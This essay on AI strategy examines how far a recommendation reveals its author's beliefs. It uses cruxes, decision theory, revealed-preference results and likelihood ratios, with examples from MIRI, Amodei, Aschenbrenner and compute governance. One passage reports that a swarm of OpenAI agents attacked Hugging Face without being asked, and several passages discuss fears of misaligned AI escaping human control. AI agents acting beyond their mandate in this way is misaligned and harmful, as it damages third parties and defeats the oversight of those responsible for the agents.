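# What a recommendation reveals about the beliefs behind it in AI strategy

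## Plans, recommendations, beliefs and cruxes

AI strategy is the branch of AI policy concerned with what governments, AI companies and researchers should do as AI systems approach and perhaps surpass human ability. Much of its literature consists of plans: essays, books, reports and draft treaties that describe the future their authors expect and recommend how to respond to it. These authors often agree in their forecasts but differ in their advice, or the reverse.

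People support government control of AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train their models, for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want governments to stop the production of new AI chips and monitor the existing ones. They expect a machine far more intelligent than people to escape human control and kill everyone, so they want to keep anyone from building one for decades. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of their book, they point out that only a few firms can make such chips and that satellites can spot the large data centres that house them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also wants governments to control chips, but his argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, rests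 on competition with China rather than loss of control. He reasoned that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, it might put more talent and capital into military uses than the United States and take a commanding lead. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies would hold the lead, perhaps for a long time, since AI systems can help to build better ones.

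People with similar beliefs about AI can also recommend opposite plans. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027 and superhuman AI soon afterwards, and he urged the United States to get there before China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team do not commit to a date, but they think another few years of progress might well take AI beyond human level in nearly every domain. They want a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. They also agree with Aschenbrenner that the American lead is small. By their estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Aschenbrenner concludes that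 the United States must widen its lead, while Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to bind every country.

### Terms for the forecasts

Scher and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 joint essay by forecasters from two opposed camps, sets a higher bar, using "strong AGI" for systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay, add that AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, and so could not be fully built inside a laboratory. If they and their co-authors each gave a date for AGI, they would be predicting somewhat different events. Superintelligence (or ASI, artificial superintelligence)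 means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

Alignment is the problem of training AI systems to behave according to human values and expectations. A misaligned system pursues something else, and people who worry about loss of control mostly worry about misaligned systems that have become too capable to stop. Both camps in the Asterisk essay regard alignment as unsolved, but they disagree about how much that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other means of control to help manage the effects of AI, while their co-authors expect those means to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

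A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, usually summarized as a median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave medians for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. When they published the scenario *AI 2027* some months earlier, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Even then, the year in the title was earlier than all three medians, so a reader who took their timelines from the title would have got them wrong.

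Quoted probabilities of catastrophe need even more care, because they often refer to different things. Scher and colleagues collect several examples. Amodei has put 10 to 25 per cent on something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said 20 per cent in 2023 for AI turning out catastrophic. In a survey from the same year, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. A civilisational disaster need not mean extinction, and a probability that assumes such AI is built is higher than one that doesn't, whenever the AI might not be built and the danger depends on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance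 of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Someone who thinks this way can consistently quote a high number for careless development and a low one for careful development.

### Recommendations, belief profiles and values

A recommendation is a course of action that a plan proposes for some actor, such as limiting chip exports. Amodei and MIRI both recommend controlling AI chips, but they disagree once the recommendation includes an actor and a number. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would forbid anyone, Americans included, to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Amodei is concerned about millions of chips reaching China, and doubts that export controls were ever meant to keep out even a few tens of thousands. Claims about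 whether two camps "want the same thing" nearly always depend on how specifically their recommendations are described.

A belief profile is a person's set of probabilities and causal judgements on the matters a plan depends on: timelines, the difficulty of alignment, misuse by criminals or states, the behaviour of rivals, and the chance of cooperation. The causal judgements matter as much as the probabilities. For example, two people can agree that China is close behind but disagree about the causal claim that an American pause would therefore give China the lead.

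Recommendations also depend on value and risk assumptions, which cover what a person counts as good or bad, whose interests count, how heavily to discount later benefits, and how much risk is acceptable for a given gain. Scher and colleagues state one of theirs explicitly, that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They support it by comparison with the nuclear industry, where society insists on strict precautions against far smaller dangers. Amodei's own range of risk estimates also starts at 10 per cent, yet he considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He may tolerate more risk, but he also holds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that careful developers can make the risk very small. Either belief could explain the difference even if their values are the same.

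### Where "crux" comes from

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's recommendation. This use of the word comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, and in particular from its "double crux" technique. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the technique. It starts with two people who disagree about some statement A, for instance that school pupils should wear uniforms. They look for another statement, B, that they also disagree about and that both their views of A depend on, instead of trading arguments about A. B might be that uniforms soften class distinctions, because pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes. The supporter would give up uniforms if B turned out false, and the opponent would accept them if it turned out true. CFAR counts finding B as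 a success even before anyone has settled it, because the two people now agree on what the answer depends on and can look for evidence.

Double crux was designed for conversation and doesn't transfer neatly to documents. CFAR's case for it is that people know the structure of their own beliefs far better than their opponents do, while in an ordinary argument each side has to guess at the other's structure and has a motive to hide its own. The version in CFAR's handbook, also by Sabien and also called *Double Crux*, describes a debater who hides the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the others. A published plan is usually an attempt to persuade, and its author isn't there to answer questions, so anyone looking for its cruxes has to do the guessing that double crux was meant to prevent.

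Not every recommendation has a single crux behind it, either. CFAR allows for a person with eight "co-cruxes", any five of which would be enough to support the conclusion, so changing their mind about one wouldn't change the conclusion. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Sabien imagines a supporter of dress codes who sees good evidence against both of his reasons and then discovers that he had others he'd never stated. The handbook also assumes that two moral, intelligent people who disagree must hold different underlying beliefs, and it doesn't give enough weight to the possibility that they value the same outcomes differently. It acknowledges that the technique hasn't yet been formally studied, but the definition of a crux is useful whether or not the workshops work.

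The definition helps most in separating a person's cruxes from their most striking beliefs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the proposed treaty opens with a striking claim, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues, however, argue for the same treaty from a 10 per cent chance of extinction. By their own account, an argument that lowered their estimate from "most likely" to one in ten should not change the recommendation. Their crux, if it is a probability at all, is somewhere lower. Unlike most authors, Amodei states one of his cruxes outright. He believes that AI can be built safely, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

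### Six recurring documents

- *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, recommends that the United States secure its AI laboratories against espionage and reach superintelligence ahead of China through a government-led project.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, recommends that states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by the threat of sabotage, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and compete in other respects.
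- *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario and not a plan, but in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* the authors' group recommends that government cap the risk companies may run, with outside assessors to measure it.
- *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends that societies build resilience to AI's harms and avoid drastic measures premised on superintelligence.
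- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.
- *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), in which Amodei recommends that companies admit permanent outside evaluators, that democracies jointly limit the pace of AI progress, and that they then seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

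### Why people read beliefs off plans

One reason is to find out where a disagreement lies, which can be hard even for the people who disagree. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop at which members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none, and the Asterisk essay grew out of that result. They still differ wildly about the long run, so anyone who expected that gap to show up in their predictions for the next few years would have looked for the dispute in the wrong place. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies, which requires knowing which differences are real.

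Another reason is to predict how an author will react to news. Amodei offers two good tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, and some observers took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei called the controls even more important than before. His argument had depended on whether China could obtain millions of chips, and in his view cheaper training only leads companies to spend the savings on smarter models. A reader who believed he favoured controls because he thought Chinese engineers couldn't catch up would have wrongly expected him to waver.

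The second test came out differently. Amodei had thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By September 2026 he wanted AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons for the change: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He also thought that current models had become worth studying. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* recorded that he still supported chip restrictions. To foresee that he would revise one recommendation and keep the other, a reader would have needed to know which beliefs each one depended on, because a general sense of Amodei as "worried" or "hawkish" would not have helped.

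People also read plans to find allies. Scher and colleagues want their halt mainly because of misalignment, but they note that it would also work against mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, and that people who don't fear misalignment may support it for those reasons. Someone who backs a halt to protect jobs, though, has no obvious reason to keep backing it once a government finds another way to protect them. Readers can just as easily mistake people for allies. In July 2026 a group of signatories called on Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, without asking any company to slow down for now. Someone who favours a pause could easily take them for supporters. The statement alone would not have settled whether they were, but Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, knew from talking to many of them and told Fortune (2026) that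 "they don't want a pause".

All three uses infer the beliefs behind a recommendation. Whether that is possible depends on how many different belief profiles would lead a reasonable person to the same recommendation, and on how many different recommendations a reasonable person could draw from the same belief profile.

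## Decision theory: why a recommendation does not identify the beliefs behind it

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. In its standard model, a person has probabilities for the ways the world might turn out and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad they would find each outcome. They choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities. A reader of a published recommendation sees which option ranked highest but not the probabilities or utilities. Because the model multiplies the two together, a change in one can offset a change in the other and leave the recommendation the same.

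### Restrict or proceed

Suppose a government can either restrict AI development or let it proceed. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if it proceeds, q the chance if it restricts, L the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of restricting, such as delayed medicines and slower growth. Restricting reduces the expected loss by (p − q)·L, so an adviser should recommend it when

(p − q)·L > C

or, dividing both sides by C, when (p − q) × L/C is greater than 1.

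Anna, Ben and Clara are three imaginary advisers. Anna thinks a restriction would cut the chance of catastrophe from 50 to 40 per cent and that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the restriction. For her the expression comes to 0.1 × 20 = 2, so she recommends restricting. Ben thinks a restriction would cut the chance from 2 to 1 per cent, but that a catastrophe would be 200 times as bad as the restriction. His figure is 0.01 × 200 = 2, so he also recommends restricting. Clara shares Anna's probabilities but thinks a catastrophe would be only 5 times as bad as the restriction. Her figure is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so she recommends proceeding.

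Sorting these advisers by recommendation would group Anna with Ben, who thinks a catastrophe is 25 times less likely than she does, and separate her from Clara, who fully agrees with her about the danger. Knowing how strongly each adviser felt wouldn't distinguish Anna from Ben, since both think the benefit is twice the cost. The ratio L/C is also hard to interpret, because it mixes facts with values. Clara may expect restrictions to be expensive, or she may give less weight to people not yet born. Charles Jones and Nick Bostrom have used economic models to explore such differences in values numerically.

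The inequality also contains only the difference between p and q, so the overall level of danger does not affect the recommendation. An adviser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent with or without a restriction has no reason to accept the restriction's drawbacks. That adviser will recommend proceeding, and a reader could easily mistake them for an optimist.

### Any probabilities can produce the same choices

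Anna and Ben agree on one choice, and one might hope that further choices would tell them apart. Sometimes they would. There is a general result, however, which the economist Jacques Drèze was pointing out as early as 1961, that limits how much further choices can do. Write p(s) for the probability a person gives to a state of the world s, and u(a,s) for the utility of taking action a in that state. Now pick any other positive probabilities p′(s) and define new utilities

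u′(a,s) = u(a,s) · p(s)/p′(s).

Multiplying u′(a,s) by p′(s) cancels p′(s) and leaves the old term, p(s)·u(a,s). This happens in every state, so the expected utility of every action and every choice stay the same.

The table below applies this to Anna's case. Its three states group possible worlds by the effect a restriction would have, assuming that a restriction never causes a catastrophe. Anna's columns use her figures, with the loss from restricting set at 1. Dora, a fourth adviser, has the same probabilities as Ben, and her utilities come from the formula.

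| State of the world | Anna: probability | Anna: proceed | Anna: restrict | Dora: probability | Dora: proceed | Dora: restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe either way | 40% | −20 | −21 | 1% | −800 | −840 |
| Catastrophe unless the government restricts | 10% | −20 | −1 | 1% | −200 | −10 |
| No catastrophe either way | 50% | 0 | −1 | 98% | 0 | −0.51 |
| Expected utility | | −10 | −9 | | −10 | −9 |

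Dora minds an unavoidable catastrophe four times as much as one that a restriction would have prevented, and she minds a restriction far more in some states than in others. These values are strange, but it isn't absurd in itself for values to depend on the state of the world. Many people would find the preventable catastrophe worse. If the formula rescales the value of every consequence in the same way, Anna and Dora will agree on every choice whose results depend on these three states, even though one of them thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and the other thinks it is 2 per cent.

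Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives a version of this formula and concludes that nobody can test from people's choices whether they hold the probabilities the theory ascribes to them, even if they do hold probabilities and their choices fit the theory perfectly. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that an observer could assign every rational decision-maker the same beliefs, such as equal probability for every state, and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their values. The observer can't even tell whether someone thinks a state is impossible or doesn't care what happens in it.

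Baccelli also notes that the rescaling leaves much of a person's values intact. Within each state the person cares about, the ranking of outcomes and the standard index of risk aversion stay the same. Under ideal conditions, an observer can therefore learn more from choices about what people want than about what they believe, which is a problem for anyone who reads plans to infer beliefs.

### What Savage's theorem requires

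Economists nevertheless often treat choices as evidence of belief, and they usually justify this with a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage supposed that a person could rank every possible "act", meaning every way of assigning a consequence to each state of the world. He proved that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, the person behaves as if maximising expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. The ranking also fixes the utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

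Choices between bets can reveal a person's probabilities. Suppose Anna can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens and one that pays $100 if a coin lands heads. If she prefers the coin, she presumably thinks the probability of a catastrophe is less than one half. The coin can then be replaced with a wheel that wins 40 per cent of the time, then 45 per cent, and so on. The point at which she switches to the wheel gives her probability. The method requires many choices, and the $100 must be worth the same to her whether or not a catastrophe happens.

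The theorem's weakest point is its requirement about the $100. Savage's axioms rule out some ways that values might depend on the state, but not the rescaling that produced Dora. Karni explains that the single set of probabilities comes from a convention that a consequence which is the same in every state also has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this convention. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued this point in papers from 1990 onwards. In Baccelli's account of their work, stricter axioms of the same kind wouldn't help, because no pattern of bets can express the assumption that utility is independent of the state. The assumption fails badly for AI catastrophe. Money is worth little to someone whose civilisation is collapsing and nothing to someone who is dead, so a person might turn down a bet on human extinction at very favourable odds while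 being nearly certain that extinction was coming.

Published plans contain much less than Savage's theorem requires. A plan makes perhaps a dozen recommendations, all of them actions the author thought worth discussing. It doesn't rank the thousands of alternatives, and it rarely includes bets. Most of the outcomes it considers, such as extinction, permanent dictatorship or the loss of a war, would also change what everything else is worth.

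Savage's framework also fits restrictions poorly because it assumes that the probabilities of states don't depend on what the person does, whereas a restriction is meant to change the probability of a catastrophe. The table avoids this problem by including the world's response to a restriction in the states. But that makes the states harder to bet on, because if a restriction is imposed and no catastrophe follows, nobody can observe whether one would have happened without it. Economists also have to deal with actions that change probabilities, as when a manager's effort affects the company's profits. Baccelli argues that in such cases the utilities will usually depend on the action too, because effort is unpleasant, and he shows that this can allow still more combinations of belief and value to explain the same behaviour.

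Richer evidence can solve the problem in principle. The abstract of *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two sets of axioms for people whose values depend on the state. One relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and doesn't guarantee a unique answer, while the other guarantees one. Karni's solution is to observe contingent plans. For each possible result of a cholesterol test, a patient decides in advance which diet and exercise to follow and which insurance to buy. The result changes the patient's beliefs, diet and exercise change the chance of a heart attack, and the insurance payout depends on whether the patient is sick or healthy. With enough such plans, an observer can find the bets whose payments exactly offset the effect of illness and use them to derive a unique set of probabilities. Someone who wrote "if evaluations find this, restrict; if they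 find that, proceed" would supply the actions planned for each result, but not the insurance choices that Karni's method also needs.

Other researchers infer beliefs by first assuming or working out what the person wants. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) concerns experiments in which people judge which of two cages a sample of balls came from. Inferring beliefs from these choices requires assuming that the reward for a right answer is known, and giving people starting probabilities very close to 0 and to 1. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that an observer can in principle learn even mistaken beliefs from decisions, but only after identifying the person's utilities, which takes rich data on choices and some normalising assumptions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) explains that one can look for an agent's goal given its behaviour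 and its picture of the world, or recover an approximation of that picture given its behaviour and its goal. A reader of AI plans has only a small sample of behaviour to start from, without the goal or the picture of the world.

### Why Manski asks people for their expectations

The econometrician Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should ask people for their probabilities directly instead of trying to infer expectations from choices. One of his illustrations is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness.

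Manski imagined six types of proposer. Some care only about their own payoff, and others care equally about both players'. Each sort comes with one of three expectations about responders:

- If proposers think that even an offer of nothing has a one-in-two chance, and that acceptance becomes certain at half the money, the selfish ones offer a quarter and the fair ones offer half.
- If they think that the chance rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises to half the money, both offer half.
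- If they think that acceptance becomes certain only when they offer everything, the selfish ones offer half and the fair ones offer two-thirds.

Four of the six types therefore offer an even split, and two of those four are selfish. The experimenters saw the offer but assumed the expectations behind it. Readers of AI plans can make the same mistake. Someone who feels sure that a restriction would cut the risk by ten percentage points may conclude that an opponent of the restriction cares little for human life, when the opponent just expects the restriction to achieve nothing.

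Economists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski thinks this is hopelessly optimistic, because economists themselves disagree about how much schooling raises earnings and so can hardly assume that teenagers know. He had also shown that the assumption can badly mislead researchers. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much schooling would raise their earnings, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the money. Experts disagree about AI catastrophe at least as much as labour economists disagree about schooling, so there is even less reason to assume that the author of a plan has the right probabilities, or the same ones as the reader.

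Asking people for their probabilities also has limits in AI strategy. The surveys that Manski reviews asked about events like losing a job or becoming a victim of crime, which happen or don't within a reasonable time, and the respondents had no cause to promote. An author who gives a probability of catastrophe in a book that calls for a treaty knows how the number will affect readers, and there is no long record of past catastrophes to check it against. The answers are still better evidence of belief than the recommendation. Manski also suggests letting people give a range of probabilities when they don't have a precise one, which would suit most people who write about AI.

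### Authors who reason badly

Everything so far has assumed that people choose correctly given their beliefs and values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, oversights and false beliefs. They suppose an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation and tries to infer both the reward function and the planner from that.

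An observer can't work out what someone wants from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits any reward function given the right planner, meaning the way the person turns wants into actions. An official who always votes for restriction may want restriction, may want nothing and vote that way out of habit, or may hate restriction and have a planner that always picks the worst available option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Some of the silliest explanations are among the simplest, and reversing both the wants and the planner gives an account about as simple as the sensible one. More observation doesn't help either, since the problem remains even when the observer knows all of the person's behaviour.

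This form of the result has little bearing on AI plans, because nobody seriously suspects their writers of aiming at the opposite of what they want. Small errors are more relevant. Clara, who recommends proceeding if she calculates correctly, would recommend restricting if she forgot to count more than half of the loss from restricting. If a reader allows for an oversight that large, Clara's beliefs and values could explain the advice to restrict, as Anna's and Ben's could.

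People consider such errors when they explain one another's behaviour. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), volunteers explained why someone had taken a certain route to a place to eat, without knowing whether that person's beliefs were accurate. Their explanations included not knowing that a nearby doughnut shop was open, wrongly believing that a noodle shop was open, and preferring a different doughnut shop. In the paper's model, false beliefs and preferences each explained the route better than inconsistency over time did.

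Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people plausibly want or how well they reason, because behaviour can't supply them. They also remark that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a plan's author is competent and has recognisable goals. But the reader supplies that assumption, and a reader who thinks the author foolish or dishonest will infer different beliefs from the same plan.

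### A crux is a counterfactual

Calling a belief an author's crux means claiming that the author would recommend something else without it. A plan shows only what the author recommends given their current beliefs, so the plan alone doesn't show whether that claim is true.

Anna and Ben both recommend a restriction, but a reader can't tell from that how either would respond to new evidence. Anna stops recommending a restriction once she thinks it would lower the risk by less than 5 percentage points, because 20 times the reduction is then less than the cost. Ben's threshold is half a percentage point. If a study convinced them both that a restriction would lower the risk by 3 points, Anna would change sides and Ben would become more committed. If they both learned that a restriction would cost four times as much as they had thought, they would both change sides.

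Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove something similar about AI systems, even for an observer who is far better placed than any reader of plans. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. The observer knows how patients with high and low blood pressure respond, that the system wants to help as many patients as possible, and that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments. Treatment 1 helps 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 per cent, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Suppose the patients then also start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that the observer can't tell apart, because both fit everything the observer has seen. Under one, the system expects treatment 1 to help 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 to help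 20 per cent, so it still prescribes treatment 1. Under the other, it expects treatment 1 to help 40 per cent and treatment 0 to help 80 per cent, so it switches to treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues also calculate limits on how strongly the system could prefer either treatment, and in other cases these limits are tight enough to rule out some decision. This is more likely when the new situation was common in the data. Likewise, it should be easier to predict how authors will respond to a kind of setback they have written about than to something they have never considered.

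Authors can partly address the problem by saying what they would do if their beliefs changed, as Amodei did when he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The reader still has to rely on his forecast of his own behaviour.

### When either reason would be enough

Some recommendations have no single crux. Suppose that Eva supports a restriction because it would make both misaligned AI and terrorist misuse less likely. She estimates that the reduction in misalignment would outweigh the restriction's drawbacks by two to one, and that the reduction in misuse would outweigh them by three to two. If she became convinced that misalignment is a myth, or that terrorists will never get hold of AI, the other danger would still be reason enough for her to support the restriction. Her recommendation is overdetermined, so neither belief is a crux. She would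 give it up only if she came to believe that neither danger is serious.

In *training regime day 9 double crux*, a LessWrong post, someone believes that the sky is yellow because two historians of sky colour, Dave and Erin, both said so, and neither would have been convincing alone. Each historian's word is a crux, because the person would drop the belief if either historian turned out to be unreliable. Yet this person and Eva would both explain themselves by giving two reasons joined by "and". Plans often list reasons this way. The list that Scher and colleagues give for their halt doesn't show whether misuse or mass unemployment would be enough for them without misalignment.

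Learning that an author has one reason for a recommendation can weaken the evidence that they have another. Suppose that an author is as likely as not to fear misalignment and, independently, as likely as not to fear misuse, and that they recommend a restriction if they fear either and not otherwise. The recommendation alone raises the chance that they fear misalignment from one half to two-thirds. If the plan also makes it clear that they fear misuse, for example in a chapter on terrorism, the chance falls back to one half, where it started, because the fear of misuse already explains the recommendation.

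Most real judgements probably rest on more than two considerations. If five considerations each provide a benefit worth 0.4 of the measure's cost, an author can abandon any two of them and still support the measure. The author may still have a crux if enough of the considerations depend on one belief. For example, fear of misalignment and fear of misuse might both depend on the belief that AI will soon become very powerful, and losing that belief would remove both. Such a belief can be hard to spot in a plan, because authors don't argue for what they and their intended readers take for granted.

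### How far a recommendation should move a reader

A recommendation is still evidence about its author's beliefs, even when a reader can't deduce them from it. The reader can update the odds that the author holds one belief profile rather than another by multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recommendation is from someone with the first profile than from someone with the second.

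Suppose an author is equally likely to belong to either of two camps, and that 80 per cent of the first camp and 60 per cent of the second support some measure. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. If the author recommends the measure, the odds that they belong to the first camp rise from even to 1.33 to 1, and the probability rises from 50 per cent to only 57. If instead 30 per cent of the first camp and 1 per cent of the second support the measure, the ratio is 30 and the probability rises to 97 per cent.

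Most people in the first camp reject one of the measures, yet supporting it is much better evidence of belonging to that camp than supporting the other. Similarly, four of Manski's six types of proposer could offer an even split, but only one could offer two-thirds. In AI strategy, a general call to control chips is probably weak evidence of anyone's forecast, since people with very different fears support it. A call for MIRI's strict limit on unmonitored chips, which would also bind Americans, is probably strong evidence.

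Seventy per cent of the first camp and 99 per cent of the second don't support the rare measure, so a plan that omits it lowers the probability that its author is in the first camp only from 50 to 41 per cent. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one author in ten is in the first camp, recommending the measure raises that probability to 77 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when the camps are equally common.

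These percentages are invented. Real ones are hard to get because finding out what share of a camp supports a measure requires asking people what they believe, as Manski advised, and sorting them into camps by their answers. When two profiles always lead to the same recommendation, as Anna's and Ben's do in this choice, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the recommendation doesn't help the reader tell which of them wrote it.

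### Do bundles of recommendations settle it?

One objection is that a plan contains many recommendations, and only a few sets of beliefs may fit them all.

Each recommendation adds an inequality, which rules out some beliefs but not others. If an author supports a restriction that costs C and opposes one that costs 4C for the same reduction in risk, then (p − q) × L/C must lie between 1 and 4. That excludes Clara, whose value is 0.5, but it doesn't separate Anna from Ben, whose values are both 2. Further restrictions with different costs won't separate them either, because each one only narrows the range for the same product.

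A choice about a danger of known size would be a better test. We could ask Anna and Ben whether they would pay C to remove a 1 per cent risk of an equally bad catastrophe from some well-measured source. Anna would say no, because 0.01 × 20 is 0.2, and Ben would say yes, because his figure is 2. The test works much like Savage's wheel of known odds and also assumes that a catastrophe is equally bad whatever causes it. Writers on AI strategy sometimes make similar comparisons. Scher and colleagues, for instance, compare AI with the nuclear industry, citing the precautions that society demands of it.

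Having too few recommendations can also leave beliefs undetermined. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), recovering beliefs from choices requires at least as many independent comparisons as there are unknown belief quantities. One of its designs had 10 unknowns and enough comparisons to recover them, though small samples provided little information about them. Its application to language models had 64 or 96 unknowns and at most 29 comparisons, so no amount of data from those designs would have been enough. A belief profile in AI strategy covers timelines, alignment, misuse, rivals and cooperation, and most of these take several numbers to describe. A dozen yes-or-no recommendations can't determine all of those numbers, although they may determine the one or two that a reader cares about.

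The strongest argument for inferring beliefs from a bundle of recommendations is that the likelihood ratios of separate recommendations multiply. Five measures, each with a weak ratio of 1.33, have a combined ratio of about 4.2, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 81 per cent. Ten such measures raise it to 95 per cent. But this holds only if the recommendations are independent within each camp, meaning that a member's support for one measure does not change the probability that they support another.

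Recommendations in AI strategy are rarely independent in this way. Some depend on others, as a cap on computing power depends on a way to monitor chips. Authors also borrow from one another's lists, and allies adopt each other's demands. If everyone who supports one of the ten measures supports all ten, then all ten together are no stronger evidence than a single recommendation, and the probability stays at 57 per cent. Partial overlap weakens the evidence nearly as much. Suppose two measures each have 80 per cent support in the first camp and 60 per cent in the second, and that 95 per cent of those who support one measure in the first camp also support the other, compared with 90 per cent in the second. Seeing both recommended brings the probability to 58 per cent, whereas independence would have brought it to 64.

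Dependence between recommendations can also help the reader. Suppose half of each camp supports export controls and half of each camp supports limits at home, so that a person's position on either measure alone is no evidence of their camp. If members of one camp support both or neither, while members of the other support exactly one, then a person's positions on the two measures together identify their camp with certainty. Amodei and MIRI differ in a similar way. Both want to keep large numbers of advanced chips out of China, but they disagree about whether the same rule should apply to Americans.

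The treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted is one of the most detailed sets of recommendations in the field. A reader could infer from it with some confidence that the researchers think superintelligence is dangerous and that a national lead offers no protection. But MIRI has argued for the treaty both from a 10 per cent chance of extinction and from the view that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, and the terms alone don't show which of these the researchers believe.

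## Compute governance: one recommendation from opposed forecasts

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres to monitor, allocate or limit AI development. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the early case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips and so much electricity that outsiders can detect the data centre. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from someone, which is much harder with data, algorithms or a finished model. Officials can measure computing power and check what a company reports. A few firms dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the machines that print the circuits.

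Because of these properties, a government could see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Someone can accept this without any opinion on how dangerous AI is or when it will surpass people, which helps explain why the recommendation has such a mixed group of supporters.

### Chip controls in December 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It bars Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China, but has licensed some sales of the H200, which is one generation older. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

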